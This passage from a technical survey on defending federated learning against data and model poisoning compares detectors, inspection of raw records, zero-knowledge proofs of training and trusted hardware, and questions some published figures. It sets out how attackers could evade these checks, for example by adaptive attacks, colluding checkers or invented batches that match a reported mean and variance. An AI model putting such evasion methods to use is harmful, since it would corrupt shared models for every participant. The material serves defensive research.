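$$\min_{X,Y}\ \lVert \hat{w} - w_{t+15}\rVert^2$$

It repeats this with different starting rounds. The examples don't have to look like anyone's real data, as long as poisoned models do worse on them than honest ones.

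In the CIFAR-10 tests, 30 of 100 clients were malicious and attacked in every round. The table gives the share of clients that each method correctly classified as malicious or honest. In the more uneven split, each client had examples of only three image classes. The Trim attack pushes the global model away from the direction of honest training, Scaling enlarges a backdoored update, and DBA splits a backdoor's trigger among several attackers.

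| Attack | SafeFL, default split | SafeFL, three classes | Seven other detectors, default split | Seven other detectors, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | 100% | 97% | 73–96% | 65–92% |
| Scaling | 100% | 96% | 75–100% | 78–89% |
| DBA | 100% | 99% | 75–100% | 72–85% |
| Scaling and DBA | 98% | 99% | 69–94% | 72–82% |
| Adaptive | 95% | 92% | 70–85% | 67–80% |

A detector that flagged nobody would be 70% accurate in these tests, because 70 of the 100 clients were honest. Some competing methods did no better than that. When there were no attackers, SafeFL classified 98 to 100% of clients correctly across five datasets, so it rarely excluded honest clients.

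The columns for false positives and false negatives seem to have been swapped in these figures. In one test, FLDetector is listed with an accuracy of 70%, a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of 0%. Flagging every client would give those error rates, but an accuracy of only 30%. Flagging nobody would give an accuracy of 70%, with the two error rates reversed. If the columns are swapped throughout, SafeFL wrongly flagged 6% of honest clients and missed 3% of malicious ones under the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10.

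The results for a simpler version, SafeFL-ML, don't fit its rule. It flags every client whose loss is above the median, so it should wrongly flag about 50 of 100 honest clients, but the paper reports an accuracy of 92 to 99% when nobody attacks. The table above uses the other version, SafeFL-CL, whose rule doesn't fix the number of clients it flags.

SafeFL-CL's accuracy also depends on how it groups the losses. Switching to another standard grouping method reduced its accuracy under the Trim attack from 100% to 70%, which is what it would score by flagging nobody. Someone running a real federation couldn't compare the methods' accuracy, because they wouldn't know which clients were malicious.

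#### What real data adds

One likely advantage of checkers' real data over synthetic data is that an attacker can't easily reproduce it. In SafeFL, the server makes its test examples from global models that every client also receives. An attacker could save those models, generate similar examples, and adjust a poisoned update until it does well on them.

Real data can also include rare cases. If only two hospitals treat a disease, their patients' data may have little effect on the global model, so 100 examples derived from that model may not represent the disease at all. A checker at one of those hospitals could test an update on data from actual patients.

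Finally, real data can keep up with changes. SafeFL creates its examples once, near the start of training, while SLVR's checkers submit a new sample every round.

Peer checking has these advantages, but checkers may lie, and the risk to privacy is greater. SafeFL has no checkers, and no client sees another's update. But its server sees every update, so SafeFL can't run under ordinary secure aggregation. Dou and colleagues also acknowledge that saving many global models may expose information about clients' data. They didn't test a peer-checking scheme, so their results don't show how much real data would have improved detection.

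### Clients with different data

Dou and colleagues' three-class test is useful evidence because it includes detectors they didn't design. Under DBA, BackdoorIndicator's accuracy fell from 100% to 74% and FLDetector's fell from 89% to 72%, both close to the 70% a detector would score by flagging nobody. SafeFL lost at most four percentage points under any attack in the table.

In another test, Dou and colleagues gradually varied how unevenly the data was split among clients, but they describe the settings inconsistently. They define $q$ as the probability that an example goes to the group of clients matching its class. With ten classes, $q = 0.1$ makes every group equally likely, so the data is IID. However, they later call 0.1 "extreme data heterogeneity", so it is unclear which results belong to the most uneven data.

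Checkers with real data have trouble too, as the original FedReview's failure on non-IID EMNIST data showed.

PoCQ makes some allowance for honest clients with unusual data. A committee member objects to an update's size only if several of the model's layers of weights (four in the experiments) have abnormal norms. Abed and colleagues expect an honest client with unusual data to stand out in only one layer. The direction test rejects an update only if it points clearly the opposite way from the reference, so an update at right angles passes. These allowances also help an attacker who alters a single layer or changes the update's direction only moderately.

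### Dishonest checkers

Neither Zhao et al. nor Andreina et al. described experiments in which checkers lied. The strongest results come from Kabir et al. and Choi et al. Their defences collect numbers from many checkers and discard the extreme ones.

PoCQ can prove that some accusations are false, but it protects less well against false clearances. Suppose an attacker reverses its update and an accomplice on the committee claims that the direction was normal. Someone would have to challenge the vote to expose the lie, but only a client whose own update was rejected can do so, and a client whose challenge fails loses reputation. These rules prevent frivolous challenges, but they also mean nobody can challenge a vote that lets a poisoned update through. If accomplices hold most of the committee's voting weight, the update will enter the global model.

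### Attackers who know the test

Choi and colleagues ran both a simple attack and an adaptive one against the same defences. In the simple attack, malicious clients reversed their updates. In the adaptive attack, they used their knowledge of the defence. These are the final accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients:

| Defence | Reversed updates | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Norm limit from clients' updates | 78.9% | 21.8% |
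| Norm limit from public data | 79.9% | 12.2% |
| Norm ball | 77.9% | 29.1% |
| Cosine | 77.5% | 22.1% |
| SLVR, accuracy score | 77.6% | 73.3% |

All five defences looked equally good until the attackers knew what to avoid. A defence tested only against simple attacks, as the earlier version of PoCQ was, could therefore fail against a better-informed attacker. The revised version's commitments force an attacker to rely on the previous round's updates, but PoCQ still detected informed attacks poorly.

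SLVR probably did better because its attackers didn't have the honest checkers' data. This is consistent with BaFFLe catching most adaptive attacks. But keeping data from attackers helps only if the poisoned model does worse on that data. In Rieger and colleagues' test, the backdoor that defeated client-side cross-validation barely affected accuracy on ordinary images.

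## Checking raw client data instead of models

A model update is only indirect evidence about the data behind it, so peer checkers struggle to tell an honest hospital with unusual patients from a careful attacker. Inspecting the raw records would often settle the question. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment, the backdoored model did well on ordinary pictures, but anyone who looked through the attacker's training pictures would have seen green cars labelled as birds. A children's hospital whose updates kept failing the checks could clear itself by showing that its scans are of children.

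Reviewers who inspect raw data can still miss malicious examples. To spot a false label, a reviewer has to know the right one. For a scan, this means asking another radiologist, who may honestly disagree with the first. A reviewer may also overlook an image in which the attacker has changed only a few pixels. But a person can notice a planted example even if it doesn't make the model less accurate or the update larger.

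### Why the records stay with their holders

An obvious objection to checking raw data is that clients chose federated learning to avoid showing anyone their records. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues point out that keeping raw data on the clients' devices helps satisfy the privacy-by-design recommendations of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In *Federify*, Keshavarzkalhori, Pérez-Solà and colleagues (2023) argue that controlling the data each client collects goes against the spirit of federated learning.

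Showing records to peers is also risky, because peers may be competitors, like the drug companies in MELLODDY, and any of them could be the attacker. If a tenth of the clients are malicious and three random peers review each hospital's sample, there is a 27% chance that a given hospital shows its patients' scans to at least one attacker. Inspectors receive the records directly, while reconstructing records from a model update is difficult and often fails.

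Data-protection law is another obstacle. The data-minimisation principle in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to process only personal data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for their purpose. Article 9 sets stricter conditions for health data. A hospital that wanted to show scans to its peers would have to explain why a less revealing check wouldn't do. Replacing patients' names with codes wouldn't remove this duty, because data that someone can still link to a person remain personal data. Sweden's privacy regulator was already concerned that someone might reconstruct patients' data from model weights, and sharing scans would reveal such data directly.

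### How many patients would a reviewer have to see?

Suppose a hospital holds 1,000 labelled scans, $f$ of them with false labels, and a reviewer examines $s$ scans chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one false label is

$$1 - \binom{1000-f}{s}\Big/\binom{1000}{s}$$

If 200 labels are false, a sample of 20 finds at least one about 99% of the time. The fewer the false labels, the larger the sample has to be:

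| False labels among 1,000 | Scans needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 200 | 14 |
| 20 | 138 |
| 5 | 450 |
| 1 | 950 |

So the hospital has to expose more patients' scans to detect subtler poisoning. In a federation of 50 hospitals, checking each one for 20 false labels would mean showing 6,900 patients' scans to outsiders.

Even these samples are too small if honest hospitals make mistakes. Suppose a typical hospital mislabels 20 of its 1,000 scans by accident, and an attacker adds another 20 false labels. Finding one wrong label then doesn't show that a hospital is malicious, and the reviewer has to distinguish an error rate of 4% from one of 2%. To misjudge no more than 5% of honest hospitals and 5% of malicious ones, the reviewer needs to check about 430 of the 1,000 scans. A pattern in the mistakes, such as all of them changing "cancer" to "healthy", would help, but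 a small sample may contain too few mistakes to reveal one.

### Linking the records to the update

A malicious hospital can pass a data inspection by showing the reviewer a clean dataset and training on a different one, or by skipping training and fabricating the update. Even if the reviewer examines all 1,000 scans correctly, they can't tell whether the update came from those scans.

To close this gap, the hospital first has to commit to its dataset, for example by publishing a hash of each record with a random number mixed in so that nobody can guess the contents. The reviewer then chooses which records to see and checks them against the hashes. If the hospital knew the sample before committing, it could clean up just those records. Finally, the hospital has to prove that its update came from the committed dataset.

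Many systems commit only to the update. In *zkFL-Health* (2025), a design for medical data, each client publishes

$$C_i = H(\Delta W_i \,\|\, r_i)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $\Delta W_i$ the update and $r_i$ a random number. As in PoCQ, the client can't swap the update later, but any update will do, whatever data it came from. The proofs that Lesaignoux and colleagues use to check the server also start from committed updates.

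### Detecting files that have changed

Jodayree (2023), in *Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis at McMaster University, proposed a check that shows the server only a few bytes of each file:

1. Before the clients collect data, the server sends each one a password and a public encryption key.
2. Whenever a client saves a data file, it also writes a key file containing the password, a checksum of the data file, and the positions and values of 75 randomly chosen bytes. It encrypts the key file so that only the server can read it.
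3. During training, the client sends the key file to the server.
4. The server asks the client for some of the recorded bytes and compares the answers with the key file. If they differ, it removes the client.

A match is evidence that the file hasn't changed since the client wrote the key file. It doesn't show that the labels were correct in the first place.

A malicious client can also get around the check. It has the password and the public key, so it can alter a file and write a new key file to match. Or it can keep the original file to answer the server's questions while training on other data. The scheme is better suited to catching an outsider who tampers with an honest client's files, although Jodayree presents it as a defence against malicious participants too.

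The 75 bytes add little protection beyond the checksum. If an attacker changes 1,000 bytes of a one-megabyte image, there is a 93% chance that the 75 include none of them. A cryptographic checksum would detect the change by itself. Jodayree calculates that an attacker who could preserve the checksum would have only a 0.78% chance of escaping detection, but this calculation assumes seven changes to a 100-character file, with half of the file's characters recorded in the key file.

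In the tests, the program accepted an unaltered text file in all 100 runs and detected an altered version. The thesis reports no attack on a model, so its results show that the program can compare files, but not that the scheme prevents poisoning.

### Federify: a correct calculation from invented records

Keshavarzkalhori and colleagues designed Federify to prove that a client calculated its contribution correctly from its private data. It trains a simple classifier called Gaussian naive Bayes, which describes each class by the mean and variance of every feature, such as the blood pressure of healthy patients. For a batch of $\beta$ records, these are

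$$\mu = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{\beta}x_k, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{\beta}(x_k-\mu)^2$$

The client encrypts both numbers and attaches a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without interacting with the client. A program on the Ethereum blockchain checks the proof and adds up the encrypted numbers. The organisations paying for the model then jointly decrypt the total, so nobody sees an individual client's records or model.

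According to Keshavarzkalhori and colleagues, the proof prevents model poisoning but not data poisoning. For this classifier, that leaves an attacker almost as free as before, because a client can submit any mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ by inventing a batch in which half the records have the value $\mu-\sigma$ and half have $\mu+\sigma$. For example, to report a mean blood pressure of 300 and a variance of 100 for healthy patients, it enters 290 for half of them and 310 for the rest. The proof passes because the calculation is correct. The published checking algorithm recomputes the means and variances without testing whether the records are plausible.

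Federify also pays clients more when their numbers are close to the global model's. This makes lying less profitable, but a children's hospital with honest, unusual data would also earn less.

Keshavarzkalhori and colleagues suggest that the proofs allow later audits, so that an auditor would examine a client's data only if a problem arose. This would expose far fewer patients than routine inspection. But different records can have the same mean and variance. Blood pressures of 120, 150 and 150 have a mean of 140 and a variance of 200, and so do 130, 130 and 160. A client could train on the first set and show the auditor the second. For the audit to be of much use, the client would have to publish a hash of its records at the start.

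A laptop with 16 GB of memory could produce the proofs for up to 15 features and batches of 1,000 records. A scan of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 50,000 features, and a neural network requires much more computation than a mean and a variance.

### Proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training provides the missing link between a dataset and an update. In federated learning, the client would publish commitments to its dataset $D$ and its update $\delta$, and prove that

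$$\delta = \text{Train}(w_t, D, s) - w_t$$

where $w_t$ is the global model and $s$ fixes the random choices, such as the order of the examples. Others learn that the equation holds but don't see $D$. *ZKBoost* (2026), which develops such a proof for a method based on decision trees, defines the guarantee precisely: anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the prescribed training yields the model.

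The definition doesn't require the dataset to be accurate. Suppose a hospital changes 20 labels from "cancer" to "healthy", commits to the altered dataset, and trains exactly as instructed. Every statement in its proof is correct. A proof of honest training can't detect data poisoning, because the client trains honestly on false data.

Such a proof would still make attacks harder, because a client couldn't multiply its update by ten or write it by hand. Attackers forced to rely on false data might need many more clients, as the data poisoners did in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments.

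A proof of training would also make sampling far more useful, because one inspection would cover every round whose proof refers to the same committed dataset. The hospital with 20 false labels would show 138 scans once, rather than a new sample with each update. New records would require another commitment and another sample.

#### Asking questions about hidden records

Auditors can learn some things about a dataset without seeing individual records. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the trainer commits to a dataset and a model and proves that the model was trained on that dataset. An auditor can then request the result of any calculation on the committed data, with a proof that the result is correct.

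An auditor could use this to ask how many scans of each disease a hospital has. The answer would be more reliable than the declarations in client-side cross-validation. The auditor could also ask how many identical scans have different labels. But if the hospital's records are false, no calculation on them can establish that a patient's diagnosis was right.

The answers can also reveal too much. If the auditor asks how many cancer patients were born on a certain day and live in a certain village, an answer of one may identify somebody. Zero-knowledge proofs hide everything except the answer, so someone still has to decide which questions the auditor may ask.

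If a scanner digitally signed each image and a laboratory signed each test result, a client could prove that its records carried valid signatures without revealing the records. This would make it hard to invent patients, but it wouldn't guarantee that a diagnosis was correct, because a doctor can sign a mistaken or dishonest one.

#### The cost of a proof

Proving that training was correct takes much more work than the training itself. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives figures for a system called VeriML, *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) for zkDL, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) for Kaizen:

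| System | What it trained | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| VeriML | A small image network on MNIST, batch of 128 | 16.7 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for the calculation alone |
| zkDL | Networks with 10 million parameters | Tens of seconds |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, a larger image network | About 15 minutes per training step |

The systems can't be ranked by speed from these times because the networks and proofs differ, but proving time could add up over a round of training. If a hospital trains for five passes over 1,000 scans in batches of 50, it takes 100 steps. At Kaizen's speed, the proof for that round would take 25 hours.

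Most systems therefore prove something simpler. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that federated systems favour proving lightweight statements to limit clients' work. In *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), for example, a client proves that it ran its model correctly on committed test data and that its update stays within a size limit. Extra proofs show that the update changed the model by a meaningful amount, which makes it harder to submit an update that does nothing. A poisoned update can also pass this check, because it changes the model too.

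*zkLLMPoT* makes a similar compromise for large language models. It proves how a committed model performs on an evaluation chosen by an auditor, but not the calculations that update the parameters during training, so the computation needed for the proof doesn't grow with the number of training steps. But this again tests a model, so it can miss a backdoor the auditor doesn't think to look for.

### Training inside trusted hardware

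Secure enclaves, which Rieger and colleagues used to check models, can also link data to an update without a zero-knowledge proof. The client loads its records into the enclave, where approved code trains the model. The enclave can then produce an attestation report (*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, 2025). The report contains a hash of the code that ran, other data about the run, and a signature made with a key that the hardware manufacturer has endorsed. If the other data include hashes of the dataset and the update, peers can confirm that the approved code produced that update from that dataset.

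*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* proposes attestation as a defence against malicious clients. Attestation helps against attacks that tamper with the training code or the finished update, but not if the records were false before they entered the enclave.

Everyone also has to trust the manufacturer and the hardware's security. Keshavarzkalhori and colleagues object that this creates a single point of failure. Each client needs suitable hardware, which is easier to arrange for 50 hospitals than for millions of phones.

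### FIDELIS: a judge trained on public data

Carney, Dagher and colleagues (2025), in *FIDELIS*, avoid inspecting private records by teaching a "judge" what normal training looks like on public ones. Whoever requests the model supplies a public dataset, and the clients do the rest:

1. Each client trains a model on the public data and measures the gradients in every batch. It uses nine statistics, such as their mean, range and skew, and summarises each with five numbers, for a total of 45.
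2. It repeats this several times and uses the results to train a judge. The judge is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats points that a few splits can separate from the rest as unusual.
3. The clients test one another's judges on clean public data and choose one by encrypted vote.
4. In each training round, every client runs every update on public test data, calculates the 45 numbers and asks the judge whether they look normal. The clients accept an update if more than half of them vote for it.

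In FIDELIS, no client has to reveal private records, but every client receives every other client's individual update. With 100 clients, that is 9,900 transfers per round if each client downloads the others' updates directly. FIDELIS therefore exposes more updates than FedReview, which uses panels of ten.

Carney and colleagues tested the scheme on pictures of cats and dogs. A quarter of the clients were malicious and poisoned 35% of their data by relabelling dogs as cats. In later rounds, the judge caught about 95 to 100% of the malicious updates, apart from a temporary drop. Its F1 score was lower, at around 70 to 75%. F1 combines precision $P$ with recall $R$:

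$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If $R$ is 97.5% and $F_1$ is 72.5%, precision is about 58%. With 25 attackers among 100 clients, the judge would flag about 24 of the attackers and about 18 of the 75 honest clients.

The global model stayed above 98% accuracy with up to 35% malicious clients, so losing honest updates did little harm. But the clients had similar data. In the experiment with 150 clients, each received 800 pictures from a collection of about 25,000, so each picture went to nearly five clients on average. The network had also already learned from other photographs, and Carney and colleagues report no accuracy for training without the judge, so it is hard to tell how much the judge contributed.

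These results are little evidence of how the judge would treat a hospital with unusual patients. The judge's only reference is training on the public dataset, so it may flag the hospital for being different. Inspecting the hospital's scans could clear it. Inspection would also have easily caught these particular attackers. With 35% of the labels false, a random sample of ten pictures would contain at least one false label about 99% of the time.

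### When limited disclosure makes sense

Showing some raw data is easiest to justify among a few institutions that know each other and have signed a contract. They can limit who sees the records, forbid copying, and agree on penalties for lying. A hospital caught falsifying labels risks its licence and reputation, while an anonymous phone user has neither at stake and can rejoin under another name.

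The reviewer also doesn't have to be a peer. An independent radiologist bound by confidentiality could examine the scans at the hospital, which would keep the scans away from competitors and possible attackers. Not every hospital needs an inspection, either. Suppose checks on the updates flag five of the 50 hospitals, two of them malicious. Examining 138 scans at each of the five would expose 690 patients instead of 6,900, and could clear the three honest hospitals, which might otherwise be suspended because their updates were unusual.

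An auditor on site could also check without a cryptographic proof that an update came from the hospital's data. If the hospital has committed to its dataset and recorded its random choices, the auditor can repeat the training for a past round and compare the result with the update the hospital sent. Small rounding differences between computers may prevent an exact match, so the parties would have to agree on a tolerance. Each round checked requires one more training run instead of a proof for every step. But if the auditor repeats ten random rounds out of 100, an attacker who cheated in only one has a 90% chance of escaping detection.

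Hospitals that can share scans for an audit still have reason not to pool all their data. Showing one auditor 138 scans after a warning exposes much less than giving every participant access to 50,000. The smaller disclosure is more consistent with data minimisation, as long as it serves a real need that checks on the updates can't meet.

However, a contract between hospitals doesn't by itself give them a legal basis for showing health data to an outside auditor, and the patients whose scans the auditor sees haven't signed it. A hospital may be eager to open its records to clear its name, but its patients are the ones who lose privacy.
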